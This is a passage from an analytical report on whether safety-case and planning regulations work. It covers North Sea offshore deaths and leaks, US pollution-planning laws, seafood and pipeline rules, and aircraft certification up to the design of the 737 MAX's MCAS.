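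In 1995 HSE estimated that companies' planned work could reduce the risk of death offshore by about 70%. The estimate rests on the 13 safety cases in which total expected deaths fell from 4 a year to 1.19. For each installation, HSE multiplied the company's figure for a worker's yearly risk of death by the number of workers. It counted two workers for every person aboard, to include those at home between shifts. One steel platform from 1978 had 155 people aboard and a yearly risk of 3.9 in 1,000, so its expected deaths were 155 × 2 × 0.0039, or about 1.2 a year. The planned work would lower the risk to 0.83 in 1,000 and expected deaths to about 0.26 a year.

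HSE noted that such figures could be checked against historical evidence. The 13 installations had about 8% of the offshore workforce. If the other installations were equally dangerous, the figures imply about 50 deaths a year across the whole industry before the work (4 ÷ 0.08) and about 15 a year afterwards.

Far fewer people died after the rules changed. HSE recorded two deaths in 1999/2000 and three in 2000/01, according to Personnel Today. It recorded only eight in the ten years to 2014/15, according to Oil and Gas Advancement. The number has kept falling, and Moore (2025) reports two deaths in the past decade and none in 2024 in *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards*.

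This comparison is a little unfair to the companies, because their calculations include rare disasters that don't show up in an ordinary year. But disasters could explain an average of 50 deaths a year only if Britain had another Piper Alpha every three or four years, and it has had only one since offshore production began in the 1960s. The calculations may also include helicopter flights, which HSE leaves out of its count of deaths. Kemp and Acheampong (2020), in *Economic and Policy Perspectives in Health, Safety and Environment*, count 38 deaths from helicopter crashes between 1997 and 2018, which adds fewer than two deaths a year.

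The sample could be unrepresentative too, since three old platforms dominate it, but the same arithmetic applied to the other ten installations still gives about 22 deaths a year for the industry. HSE may also have doubled the risk by mistake. It defined the risk as that of a person continuously exposed to the dangers, so if the companies used the same definition, HSE should not have counted workers who were at home. Halving 22 to correct for this leaves 11 deaths a year, still well above the number recorded.

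So the companies almost certainly overstated the danger. Doing so is sensible when designing a platform, but it makes the figures unreliable for estimating how many lives the work saved. HSE argued that many of the errors would cancel out when comparing risk before and after the work, but they cancel only if the company overstated every danger by the same factor.

Suppose a company calculates 8 expected deaths a century from gas fires and 2 from everything else, and plans work that will prevent 85% of the deaths from fires. The calculated total falls from 10 to 3.2, or by 68%. But if the company overstated the danger of fires tenfold, the true total falls from 2.8 to 2.12, or by only 24%.

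Individual installations also differed widely from the average. The one with the highest individual risk, a small platform that is usually unmanned, showed no reduction. The newest began production in 1993, and its designers had probably worked on it while the regulations were being developed, yet its owner still found ways to cut the risk by 60%. This is better evidence for safety cases than the overall figure, because the reduction can't be attributed to repairing an obsolete platform. But it is only one installation, and the company calculated the reduction itself.

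The real fall in deaths doesn't establish whether safety cases improved safety, because most offshore deaths have causes that safety cases weren't meant to prevent. HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) lists four deaths between 2012 and 2021, none of them from a fire or an explosion. One person drowned or suffocated, one fell from a height, one died during routine lifeboat maintenance, and one was trapped when something collapsed.

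### Counting leaks

Leaks of oil and gas, which the industry calls hydrocarbon releases, are a better measure of the danger of an explosion. The Piper Alpha disaster began with a leak, and British installations reported 4,294 leaks between 1992 and 2012, enough for statistical analysis. Leaks are also suitable for testing the predictions of HSE's economists, who expected safety cases to bring £1.1 billion of benefits by 2006 from a lower risk of catastrophe, and £1.5 billion to £3.5 billion from fewer less serious accidents.

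Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, studied leaks from 1995 to 2011. They combined HSE's leak database with inventories of every structure that had operated in British waters, and left out spills of fluids such as diesel and lubricating oil. They sorted the installations into groups by type, location, water depth and age, and fitted a model of this form to the number of leaks in each group each year:

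expected leaks = number of installations × exp(a + b × year + c)

Here c stands for the group's characteristics, such as deep water or old age. If b is negative, leaks per installation fall by the same percentage every year.

The model estimated a fall of 3.2% a year. A second version, which allows leaks to vary more from group to group than pure chance would produce, estimated 3.6%. There are 16 yearly steps between 1995 and 2011, so the leak rate at the end was 0.968¹⁶ = 0.59 or 0.964¹⁶ = 0.56 of the rate at the start. That is a total fall of 41% or 44%. (The paper itself gives 21% for the whole period, but it seems to have misread an estimate of 0.21 fewer leaks per group per year as a percentage.)

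The fall is a little smaller than HSE had hoped. Its economists thought better management should "easily" reduce accidents by 5% to 10% a year for five years and by 2.5% to 5% a year for the next five. That compounds to a fall of 32% to 54% over a decade, while the estimated trend in leaks gives a fall of 28% to 31%.

Acheampong and colleagues conclude that the decline reflects the commitment of companies and the regulator to the principles of the safety case regime. Their data can't show this. The figures begin in 1995, when the regulations had been in force for two years and companies had known of Lord Cullen's recommendations for five. If the new rules had a large and immediate effect, much of it came too early for the study to detect. The study also has no comparison group, so it can't distinguish a decline caused by safety cases from one caused by better equipment.

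The trend is also fragile. Acheampong and colleagues ran further versions that took account of the oil price and of how much oil and gas the installations produced. Only the estimates in the first row are statistically reliable:

| What the model includes | Yearly change in leaks, simple version | Yearly change, version allowing more variation |
|---|---|---|
| Trend and installation characteristics | −3.2% | −3.6% |
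| The same, plus oil price | −0.8% | −5.1% |
| The same, plus oil price and production | +2.1% | −2.9% |

The headline figure depends on leaving out the oil price. There is a good reason to include it, because companies cut costs when oil is cheap and may cut maintenance. This doesn't mean that the oil price caused the fall. Prices rose for much of the period, so it is hard to separate the effect of a higher price from the effect of time passing.

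The sample may also be a problem. Sorting the installations into 60 groups over 17 years gives 1,020 combinations of group and year, and 486 of those had no leaks. The models appear to use only the other 534. Some of the 486 probably contained no installations, since there are few deep-water installations in the shallow southern North Sea. But if others contained working platforms, the analysis left out the best results.

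### A decline that started ten years late

Acheampong and colleagues also estimated each year's leak rate separately, without assuming a steady trend. In the table, 1.00 means the same leak rate as in 1995, after adjusting for the installations' characteristics.

| Year | Leak rate | Year | Leak rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1.02 | 2004 | 1.03 |
| 1997 | 0.96 | 2005 | 0.90 |
| 1998 | 0.98 | 2006 | 0.74 |
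| 1999 | 0.95 | 2007 | 0.70 |
| 2000 | 1.08 | 2008 | 0.58 |
| 2001 | 1.01 | 2009 | 0.60 |
| 2002 | 1.00 | 2010 | 0.59 |
| 2003 | 0.96 | 2011 | 4.71 |

The figure for 2011 can't be right. It implies that installations leaked almost five times as often as in 1995, but HSE counted only 105 oil and gas leaks in 2012, about half the yearly average for the previous two decades. The figure is most likely a data error, which would have made the overall trend look flatter than it was. The true fall by 2010 was therefore probably closer to the 41% in the table than to the fall implied by a steady 3.2% a year.

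The leak rate barely changed for nine years after 1995, then fell by about 40% in four years. If writing and defending safety cases prevented leaks, one would expect the rate to fall soon after companies did most of that work in the early and mid-1990s. This study could have missed an earlier fall, but that would not explain the later one.

The first decade looks better when major leaks are counted separately. The estimates treat all leaks alike, but in Kemp and Acheampong's separate figures, minor leaks increased between 1998 and 2005 while major leaks fell from an average of 15 a year around 2000 to about six in the mid-2000s. The increase in minor leaks may simply mean that crews became more willing to report them. Since a major leak is much more likely to destroy a platform, the fall in major leaks is the strongest evidence for the regime in the leak data, although it has no comparison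 group either.

The leak rate started falling around 2005, just as operators no longer had to resubmit their safety cases every three years. HSE was also starting to inspect about 100 installations, where it found worn pipes and valves of the kind that leak. If the inspections caused the fall, checking the equipment achieved more in a few years than a decade of reviewing documents had. Supporters of safety cases could fairly reply that inspectors used them to decide what to check.

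The fall may have other explanations. Kemp and Acheampong give much of the credit to Step Change in Safety, a campaign that industry trade associations founded in 1997 to halve injuries. But the fall began eight years later, so the campaign could explain it only if it worked very slowly. HSE started a programme on deck and drilling operations in 2003, but it concentrated on lifting, where accidents injure people but don't usually cause leaks. High oil prices gave companies more money for repairs, and production fell after 1999, so less oil and gas was passing through the equipment.

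Acheampong and colleagues could not test the two most promising explanations, maintenance spending and inspections, because companies kept their spending confidential and the researchers didn't know how HSE chose which installations to inspect. With both sets of records, someone could still find out whether leaks fell first on the platforms that inspectors visited or on those whose owners spent more.

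### Leaks since 2011

The industry agreed to reduce leaks to about 94 a year by March 2013. It missed the target, with 105 in 2012 and 118 in 2013, but serious leaks have since become less common. The most recent figures come from HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2025* (2026), which says they have not been validated.

| Year | Major | Significant | Minor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 8 | 39 | 58 |
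| 2016 | 2 | 28 | 37 |
| 2021 | 1 | 15 | 53 |
| 2024 | 0 | 27 | 65 |
| 2025 | 0 | 19 | 48 |

The last two rows are not quite comparable with the others, because they include spills of diesel, hydraulic oil and similar fluids. These spills made up four of the 19 significant releases in 2025. Without them, the total is 15, the same as in 2021.

Production has fallen too, and a smaller industry should have fewer leaks, so HSE divides the number of leaks by the amount of oil and gas produced. This rate was the same in 2012 and 2021, at 67 leaks for every million barrels of daily production. But the 2021 count appears to include 22 spills of other fluids, a category for which HSE lists none in 2012. Without them, the 2021 rate would be about 51, roughly a quarter lower than in 2012.

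Even the division into major, significant and minor leaks takes a good deal of judgement. In May 2025, officials classified a release of 6,890 kilograms of gas from the Golden Eagle platform as minor. Three months earlier, they had classified a release of 50 grams on the Magnus platform as significant. Where gas escapes matters as well as how much, since gas that blows away over the sea is less dangerous than gas trapped near machinery. HSE (2025) told a meeting with companies and unions that some significant gas releases in 2024 had ended up in a lower category for such reasons. It also reported a rapid rise in leaks in the last quarter of that year, and a union representative raised the problem of overdue maintenance.

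HSE's *Quarterly Offshore Hydrocarbon Release Report 2026* (2026) lists 17 releases in the first three months of 2026, two fewer than in the same period of 2025. One was the first major release since at least the start of 2024. On 22 February, 500 kilograms of hydraulic oil escaped on Piper B, the platform that replaced Piper Alpha.

Inspection results are less encouraging than the figures for deaths or leaks. HSE's inspectors score each installation on topics such as maintenance and the control of dangerous work. They rated 26% of topics poor or worse in 2021 and, according to Moore, 30% in 2024, when maintenance was the most common problem. Inspectors make more visits to the installations they worry about, so the scores probably make the industry look worse than it is. Still, each of these installations had an accepted safety case describing how its owner would maintain it.

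### Comparisons between countries

A country that did not require safety cases could serve as the missing comparison group. Nancy Leveson, who had warned about confirmation bias in safety cases, wrote in 2011 that some industries using them had "experienced much higher accident rates", and gave offshore oil as her example. Wilkinson replied that she cited no source and that the published data, including those for the North Sea, did not support her claim.

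Wilkinson is right that Leveson's claim lacks support, and it isn't clear what she was comparing offshore oil with. If she meant industries such as aviation, a higher accident rate may only show that drilling into high-pressure gas is dangerous. But Wilkinson's evidence doesn't refute her claim. The British figures he cites start in the late 1990s, so they can't show what happened before safety cases, and they don't cover other countries.

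*Regulatory approaches* (2017), in the *Journal of Loss Prevention in the Process Industries*, compared data on major incidents, spills and deaths in oil and gas operations in the United States with data from Britain, Norway and Australia. It found no basis for calling either the American approach or the safety case superior. It also described the data as incomplete and called for countries to report incidents consistently. A comparison this rough could easily miss a real difference, so it is weak evidence that the two approaches work equally well.

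The latest figures for Norway and Britain, from 2025, are hard to compare. Havtil, the Norwegian offshore safety regulator, reports no fatal accidents and five leaks that did not catch fire, while Britain had 67 releases. But Norway's five are listed among its indicators of major accidents, whereas Britain's 67 include 40 grams of gas on one platform and spills of lubricating oil on several others. Norway also had 34 near-misses with the potential for a major accident in 2025, not counting those involving helicopters, and the level has been stable since 2013.

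American figures are even harder to use. According to BSEE (2025), the US offshore safety regulator, companies in federal waters have had to submit performance data only since 2010. BSEE publishes a rate that covers all recordable injuries and illnesses, whereas the British figures leave out most injuries that keep someone off work for a week or less. Up to 2020, the American offshore rate was lower than the rate for the country's oil and gas industry as a whole, but this comparison is within one country and doesn't measure the effect of safety cases. Wilkinson adds that injury rates are a poor guide to explosion risk because the two don't rise and fall together.

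Even with identical reporting, the installations would differ. Acheampong and colleagues found that British installations in more than 100 metres of water had between 1.7 and 2.1 times as many leaks as similar ones in shallower water. In the simple version of their model, installations in the southern North Sea had less than a quarter as many leaks as those in the north. All these installations came under the same safety case rules. Acheampong and colleagues also cite American research which found that large platform complexes in the Gulf of Mexico were over 12 times as likely as others to have an accident or a spill. The Gulf has thousands of facilities, so a simple average per platform would mostly reflect how many are small.

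Reporting rules don't affect the count of disasters, but disasters are too rare to show whether safety cases reduce the risk. Eleven people died on Deepwater Horizon in 2010, while Britain has had no platform disaster on the scale of Piper Alpha since it adopted safety cases. But if the two countries had equally large industries and the same risk, a single disaster would have had a 50% chance of happening in American waters. Britain's own record is only slightly more informative. At an average of one such disaster every twenty years, the chance of none between 1993 and 2026 would be about 19% if the new rules did nothing and 44% if they halved the risk.

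A fairer test would match British platforms with Norwegian or Dutch ones of the same age, size and water depth, count the same kinds of leak on both, and see whether the British ones improved more after 1993. It may be too late to do this well, because HSE's leak database starts in 1992, only a year before the regulations came into force and well after companies had begun to prepare for them.

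## Planning requirements tested against comparison groups

In the early 1990s, fourteen American states passed laws requiring factories to plan how they would reduce toxic chemicals. Factories in other states had no such duty, so researchers had a comparison group, which the North Sea lacks. The laws required each plant to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures, but didn't prescribe equipment or pollution levels. Comparing the two groups therefore tests the duty to analyse and plan, which is only part of the duty to justify.

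### How a comparison group works

Suppose plants in a state with a planning law released an average of 100 tonnes of toxic chemicals a year before the law and 70 tonnes afterwards. The law doesn't necessarily deserve credit for the whole fall, because plants in other states may have been cutting their releases too:

| | Before the law | After the law | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| State with the law | 100 | 70 | −30 |
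| State without the law | 150 | 130 | −20 |

Comparing the two states only after the law would also be misleading, because the plants without the law started from a higher level. The better estimate is the difference between the two changes, which is 10 tonnes. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Comparing a state that passed a planning law with one that didn't assumes that, without the law, pollutant releases would have fallen by the same amount in both. That may be false if the state passed the law because its residents were already putting pressure on polluters. Researchers can check whether releases in the two states followed similar trends before the law, though this doesn't prove that the trends would have stayed similar without it.

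The result can also depend on whether the comparison uses tonnes or percentages. If releases in the second state had fallen from 200 tonnes to 160, the law would look harmful in tonnes, because plants there would have cut 40 while plants under the law cut 30. The law would still look helpful in percentages, because those cuts are 20% and 30% of each group's releases.

### Toxic chemicals in fourteen states

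In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared just over 31,000 manufacturing plants in states with and without planning laws. The plants reported their chemical releases to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public register. A plant must report a listed chemical if it makes or uses more than a threshold amount.

Bennear found that plants under the planning laws cut the total weight of their releases more than other plants did. They were also more likely to practise source reduction, which means changing production to create less waste. She also tested whether they reported fewer chemicals, but she mentions no such effect in her summary of the results.

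Coglianese and Nash report in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that Bennear, in an earlier chapter, put the difference at nearly 60,000 pounds. For scale, the average plant in another study of the same register released about 252,000 pounds a year. If the 60,000 pounds is also a yearly figure and the plants were similar, the laws cut releases by roughly a quarter of that average, a large effect for rules that didn't require any plant to pollute less.

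The National Academies' 2018 report on regulating high-hazard industries warns that the effects of planning rules may be hard to sustain, citing Bennear's article among other research. Managers solve the easier problems first, and at some firms planning then becomes a paperwork exercise. British oil companies complained similarly about resubmitting their safety cases every three years.

The register is also an imperfect measure of danger. A pound of a mild irritant counts the same as a pound of a potent poison. A plant that cuts its use of a chemical from just above the reporting threshold to just below it can stop reporting that chemical, so its recorded releases of it fall to zero while its real releases hardly change. The increase in source reduction makes it less likely that Bennear found only a change in reporting, but source reduction is self-reported too.

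The duty to plan could also make plants report more pollution, because a plant that maps its processes for the first time may discover releases it had never counted. The law would then look less effective than it was.

### How much the trend matters

*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior* (Bui, 2011) illustrates how badly a simple before-and-after comparison can mislead. Bui studied 38 state pollution prevention programmes. Most of their measures were something other than a duty to plan, such as technical advice, grants, awards, filing fees and penalties for failing to report. Her main sample was 7,157 plants that reported to the register every year from 1988 to 2003.

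Average releases were more than 39% lower after a state adopted a programme than before. But Bui used the different adoption dates to separate the programmes' effect from the trend, and estimated that they had reduced releases by only 11.5% to 12.4%, less than a third of the fall. Some of the rest had obvious causes, such as the Montreal Protocol, an international treaty that was phasing out ozone-depleting chemicals during the same years.

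Bui also estimated that the federal Pollution Prevention Act of 1990 reduced average releases by 65% to 76%. This estimate deserves much less confidence because the Act applied to the whole country at once, so no state could serve as a comparison, and because Congress amended the Clean Air Act in the same year.

Even the estimates for the state programmes vary a lot. Programmes reduced releases by 24% in states that acted early and by 5% in states that acted late. But a simple before-and-after comparison had shown smaller reductions in the early states than in the late ones. Because adjusting for other influences reversed that order, the result depends heavily on whether the adjustments are right.

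The spread of ideas between states may explain the gap. Bui found strong signs that programmes in one state affected plants in others. A plant in a state that adopted its programme late may have copied a cleaner process from an early adopter years before its own state acted, leaving less for the local programme to achieve. If ideas also spread this way under the planning laws, Bennear's comparison plants benefited from those laws too, and her estimate of their effect is too low.

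Technical advice and education reduced releases most. Penalties for failing to report were mostly ineffective, but reported releases did fall for chemicals that regulators could easily monitor. Filing fees seemed to increase releases, but Bui suspects that they changed plants' reporting more than their actual releases. Regulators had no way to verify most of the figures.

### Weaker and null results

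Researchers at a Harvard University conference presented four studies of efforts to improve how companies manage their environmental effects. Bennear's study was the most favourable. Coglianese and Nash drew on the conference and concluded that the effects of these efforts range from "clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent".

Richard Andrews and colleagues surveyed 3,200 manufacturing plants. Some had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer demanded it, while others had neither a system nor a customer asking for one. Managers with a system reported greater improvements in energy use, recycling, and spills and leaks than managers without one, but the two groups did not differ significantly on other measures. The study had a comparison group, but it relied on managers' own accounts of their performance, and those who had put effort into installing a system had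 a reason to believe it worked.

Jason Scott Johnston studied a voluntary programme for metal-finishing shops that the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) launched in 1998. About 300 firms joined, and their pollution was lower than in 1992, which an evaluator could easily have taken as a sign of the programme's success. But many of the improvements came before the programme began, and Johnston judged its effect to be limited at best.

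The fourth study examined an EPA campaign to clean up the Charles River in Boston. Water quality improved significantly, but Tapas Ray and Kathleen Segerson argued that inspections and enforcement actions were a major reason. The campaign had directed inspectors' attention to the river, so it may have helped mainly by increasing enforcement.

Some people at the conference suspected that formal systems accompany good performance without causing it. Managers who care about pollution may be more likely both to install a system and to pollute less. An experienced consultant said that companies that want to manage themselves well get more from a system than companies forced to adopt one. If so, studies of volunteers will overestimate what a compulsory rule can achieve. Bennear's study largely avoids this problem because the states imposed the duty on both willing and unwilling plants.

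*Compliance Management Systems* (2021) reviewed later research on the systems companies use to make sure they obey the law. It found some qualified evidence that firms with certain types of system break fewer rules and manage risks better. Many firms choose to install these systems, so the same doubt about volunteers applies. In *Flexible Environmental Regulation*, Bennear and Coglianese call the gains from rules that leave companies more choice "marginal and at times only potential", and ask whether they are large enough to justify using such rules more widely. Bennear produced the strongest favourable evidence, so her caution carries some weight.

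### Hazard plans for seafood

Seafood made up 0.7% of the food Americans ate around 2000 but caused about 15% of their foodborne illness. Since December 1997, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has required seafood processors to follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points. A processor must list the hazards that are reasonably likely to occur and identify the steps where it can control them. It then sets limits for those steps (such as a maximum temperature), monitors them, decides what to do when something goes wrong, and keeps records to check that the system works.

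Alberini, Lichtenberg and colleagues (2005), in *Was It Something I Ate?*, studied 14,255 records from 4,443 American seafood plants, covering roughly the first four and a half years of the seafood rule. They report that the FDA had to approve each plant's plan and then inspect the plant to check that it was followed. This makes the rule more like a safety case than a simple duty to plan.

The review was much weaker than it sounds. In 1999, 22% of the FDA's inspections found a plant without the hazard plan it needed. These plants were evidently operating anyway, whereas an offshore platform could not legally operate without an accepted safety case. The General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress, checked a sample of 97 inspection records and judged between 16% and 23% of the plans inadequate. It also complained that too many inspections covered only paperwork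 because the plant wasn't processing the relevant product that day.

The FDA had said it would concentrate on the riskiest products, such as smoked fish. Alberini and colleagues found no sign that it did, or that it paid more attention to plants with a record of violations. The FDA aimed to inspect every plant once a year, but 80% of plants had four inspections or fewer over the whole period.

The study had no group of plants without the rule, so it can't show whether hazard plans made seafood safer. But the same inspectors also enforced older hygiene standards in the same plants, which lets the study compare compliance with the two. Plants that faced a greater threat of inspection were more likely to comply with the hygiene standards. The threat also seemed to improve compliance with the hazard plans, but this effect was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

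One possible explanation is that inspectors can recognise a dirty floor more reliably than a poor hazard plan, so a plant has less to fear from neglecting its plan. But the uncertain effect may not be zero, and the two effects might be the same size. Alberini and colleagues also found that following the hazard plan didn't make a plant more likely to meet the hygiene standards, although the FDA had expected the two to reinforce each other.

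Illness trends alone don't show whether hazard plans improve safety. From 2000, illnesses from the pathogens associated with seafood increased, while those associated with meat, dairy products and eggs declined. Yet meat had been under a rule similar to the seafood rule since the US Department of Agriculture adopted it in 1996. Since illnesses moved in opposite directions under similar rules, something else must have affected at least one of the two trends.

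### Chemical accidents and pipelines

Two federal rules require American plants that hold large quantities of dangerous chemicals to assess the risks, write procedures to prevent accidents, and keep improving how they manage their operations. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration issued its process safety management rule in 1992 to protect workers, and the Environmental Protection Agency issued its risk management rule in 1996 to prevent accidental releases.

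At the Harvard conference, Paul Kleindorfer presented an analysis of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 chemical facilities. He found that economic conditions, regulation and pressure from the surrounding community all influenced accident and injury rates. The analysis helps explain why some plants have more accidents than others, but it doesn't show how many would have happened without the federal rules.

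A researcher might measure a rule's effect by comparing plants just above the quantity of chemicals that triggers it with plants just below, since these should be similar in most other ways. But companies can choose which side of the threshold to be on. The National Academies describe a 1998 study by Chinander, Kleindorfer and Kunreuther, which found that some smaller firms avoided having to write a risk management plan by storing chemicals away from the plant. Some of those chemicals ended up in unsafe conditions, so the rule increased the danger there. The comparison would count these firms as plants without the rule, so any accidents at their off-site stores could make the rule look better than it was.

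The costs are uncertain too. One person at the conference guessed that the paperwork for EPA's rule took close to 100,000 hours of managers' time a year and cost tens of millions of dollars. Preventing one large explosion could justify that expense, but nobody can tell whether the rule is worth it without an estimate of how many accidents it prevents.

The National Academies looked more closely at planning rules for pipelines than for any other transport industry. After a series of major failures, the US pipeline regulator required operators to set up "integrity management" programmes, in which they look for defects, decide which are most dangerous and repair them. The early rules applied to large pipelines where a leak could seriously harm people or natural resources nearby. Today nearly all operators must have such a programme.

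Because the rules took effect in stages, a researcher could compare failures on pipelines covered early with failures on those covered later. The comparison would have to allow for differences in age, pressure and surroundings. Operators that ran both may also have applied lessons from one to the other, which would hide part of the benefit. The National Academies' committee judged that the pipeline rules' effect on the risk of incidents was "difficult to ascertain".

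Small gas utilities complained that they lacked the engineers to design a management system and said they would prefer direct instructions. The regulator responded with a computer program called SHRIMP, which helps small operators produce a plan. The program is a sensible way to spread good practice, but utilities that rely on it may do less of the thinking that planning rules are meant to encourage. The regulator has also been adding more specific requirements because it was worried about some operators' safety performance.

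Many offshore drilling contractors work around the world and already had management systems before the United States required them, because Britain or another country did. The American rule may have changed little at those companies, so its effect could be small even if management systems prevent many accidents. Before measuring the effect of a planning rule, researchers need to know how many companies were already planning.

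### Whether an outsider's judgement matters

Planning rules differ in who has to read the plan and when:

| Rule | Who judges the plan | Evidence on results |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic chemical planning in 14 US states | Bennear's average covers all 14 states, however closely officials read the plans | Larger reductions in releases than in other states |
| US pipeline programmes | Government inspectors, once the programme is running | Effect hard to determine |
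| US offshore management systems | Independent auditors, within two years and then every three years | Effect hard to determine |
| US seafood hazard plans | The FDA, through approval and inspection | Inspection threat had no clear effect on compliance with plans, and there was no comparison group |
| British offshore safety cases | HSE, before the installation may operate | Leaks eventually fell, but there was no comparison group |

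The best evidence of a benefit comes from pollution rules, but outside scrutiny is closest under offshore safety rules. Comparing their results can't show what scrutiny adds, because the industries, the hazards and the quality of the evidence all differ. Researchers could learn more by checking whether, among the fourteen states, releases fell further in those where officials read and criticised the plans.

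Some indirect evidence suggests that checking matters when a regulator can verify facts. Reporting penalties worked for chemicals that officials could easily monitor, inspections seem to have helped clean up the Charles River, and the threat of inspection improved hygiene in seafood plants. In each case, officials could test the water or look at the floor, so this evidence doesn't show that a plant becomes safer when an official reads its plan and questions the reasoning.

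The National Academies thought the method of review should depend on the regulator's resources. The American offshore regulator requires companies to hire independent auditors because it has trouble recruiting its own, but it still needs people who can judge whether the auditors are competent.

### From common harms to rare disasters

The National Academies found that planning rules appear to have reduced risk in some settings. They concluded that claims about different types of regulation are "too often anecdotal" and that systematic research is lacking. They accepted that a rule might reduce the risk of catastrophes without anyone being able to prove it.

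Even a perfect comparison group wouldn't solve this problem. Suppose 15,000 chemical plants would have 2,000 accidents over some period without a planning rule. If a rule covering half the plants prevented a tenth of their accidents, those plants would have about 900 accidents and the others about 1,000. If accidents are independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about one time in forty, so researchers could be fairly confident that the rule worked.

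Suppose a rule is meant to prevent disasters, and each plant without it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of one each year. A thousand of these plants would average two disasters in twenty years. If the rule halved the risk, a thousand plants with it would average one. Even then, the plants with the rule would have fewer disasters than the plants without it only about 61% of the time. They would have the same number 21% of the time and more 18% of the time.

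The National Academies recommend tracking near misses instead, but preventing near misses, like preventing gas leaks, may not prevent disasters. Bennear's result is even less useful for judging whether planning requirements prevent disasters, because a plant can reduce its routine releases without making an explosion any less likely.

Planning may also work better for pollution than for disasters because reducing waste can save companies money. A plant that wastes less of a chemical buys less of it, so a search for ways to reduce waste can pay for itself. Coglianese and Nash suggest that companies often overlook such savings because looking for them takes time. A planning law requires companies to look, and the savings then give them a reason to act on what they find. A precaution against disaster, such as a second valve on the seabed, saves the operator no money in a year without an accident.

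Many people at the Harvard conference thought that the most important environmental improvements required large investments, and doubted that planning alone would persuade companies to make them. The same probably applies to major accident hazards. The power to refuse a safety case could push companies to make investments that a planning law might not. Some of the changes that offshore companies made or promised after HSE questioned them cost up to £8 million, and a company that only had to keep a plan on file could have postponed them.

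## Aircraft certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

A new airliner can't carry passengers until an aviation regulator has certified its design, so its manufacturer faces much the same barrier as the owner of a North Sea platform. In the United States the regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Some of its rules prescribe fixed tests of how the aircraft handles, while others require the manufacturer to work out how each system could fail and to show that dangerous failures will be rare enough.

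The results have been excellent. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) put the five-year worldwide average at one fatal airliner crash in every 2.5 to 3 million flights. That record doesn't show how much credit belongs to the fixed rules and how much to the manufacturers' analyses. But two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, exposed weaknesses in both the rules and the analyses. The crashes prompted the review, which was carried out by specialists from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities.

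### Sorting failures by severity

The safety assessment of an aircraft system starts with a list. Engineers write down what the system does and the ways each function could go wrong, such as stopping when the crew needs it or starting when nobody wants it. They then class each failure by what it would do to the aircraft and the people aboard. *AC 25.1309-1*, the FAA's guidance on these assessments, establishes the principle that the more severe a failure is, the less likely it must be. The rule itself uses words, which engineers usually read as these figures:

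| Class of failure | Typical effect | Limit in the rule | Usual reading, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | Much more work for the crew, smaller safety margin | Remote | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Crew may struggle to cope, a few people may die | Extremely remote | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Extremely improbable, and never from a single failure | 1 in 1 billion |

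A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 333 years to fly a billion hours. No test programme can confirm a failure rate as low as one per billion hours, so the manufacturer has to argue that its design achieves it.

In a hypothetical design, a function adjusts a control surface using one sensor. The sensor gives a badly wrong reading once in 100,000 flight hours (10⁻⁵), and each wrong reading moves the surface when it shouldn't. If the engineers class that movement as major, one sensor just meets the limit. If they class it as hazardous, the sensor fails 100 times too often. They could add a second sensor and make the function switch off whenever the two disagree. The surface would then move wrongly only if both sensors were wrong in the same hour, which happens once in 10 billion hours (10⁻⁵ × 10⁻⁵ = 10⁻¹⁰) if they fail independently. That would satisfy even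 the catastrophic limit. But if ice or a flock of birds disables both sensors once in 10 million hours, the true rate is 10⁻⁷, and the safety argument has the same flaw that British regulators found in the argument for the EPR reactor.

The same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on how someone classifies its failure. This classification takes judgement, even though the calculations that follow look exact.

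### A software standard that leaves out its reasons

This arithmetic doesn't work well for software, because a program doesn't wear out. A faulty line of code fails every time the conditions that trigger it occur. Aviation relies instead on DO-178C, the industry's software standard. *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* (Rushby, 2015) explains that DO-178C sets 71 objectives for the most critical software and fewer for less critical software. A company may use a different method if it can show that the method meets the same objectives, but this is hard to show because DO-178C doesn't explain how its own methods meet them.

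The standard still seems to work. Rushby, a computer scientist, knew of no serious aircraft incident that investigators had traced to faulty software, as opposed to software that correctly followed faulty requirements. He suspects that the committee had a sound argument in mind but never wrote it down. When he tried to reconstruct the argument behind one section, he could easily explain two of its seven objectives, which check that the software's requirements include everything the system needs and nothing else. The purpose of the other five was less obvious, but he concluded that some of them exist to raise confidence in the main checks.

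A second paper, Rushby's *On the Interpretation Of Assurance Case Arguments* (2015), illustrated how such an objective might help. He built a probability model of software testing in which a faulty program passed its tests 33% of the time. When he added a rule that engineers must first check whether the specification can be tested, the figure fell to 13%. He made up the probabilities, so the model shows only that an objective that looks like paperwork could matter a good deal.

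DO-178C counts against the view that safety depends on spelling out the reasoning. Airlines have flown safely for decades on software that met a list of objectives, though nobody can say exactly which objectives made it safe. Rushby worries that past success may be a poor guide for new kinds of system, and that nobody can look up the reasons behind the objectives to check whether they still hold.

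The standard is also limited to checking that a program does what its requirements specify. Engineers use separate guidance to judge whether those requirements are safe. On the 737 MAX, the software moved the tail as its designers had specified, but the specified behavior was dangerous.

### How MCAS grew

In 2011 Boeing decided to fit larger, more efficient engines to the 737, a design first certified in 1967. The aircraft sits so low that the new engines had to be mounted further forward and higher up, which changed how it handled when the nose was high. Boeing corrected this with software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing on the tail. MCAS relied on a sensor on the side of the nose that measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air. The aircraft had two of these sensors,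 but MCAS used only one on each flight.

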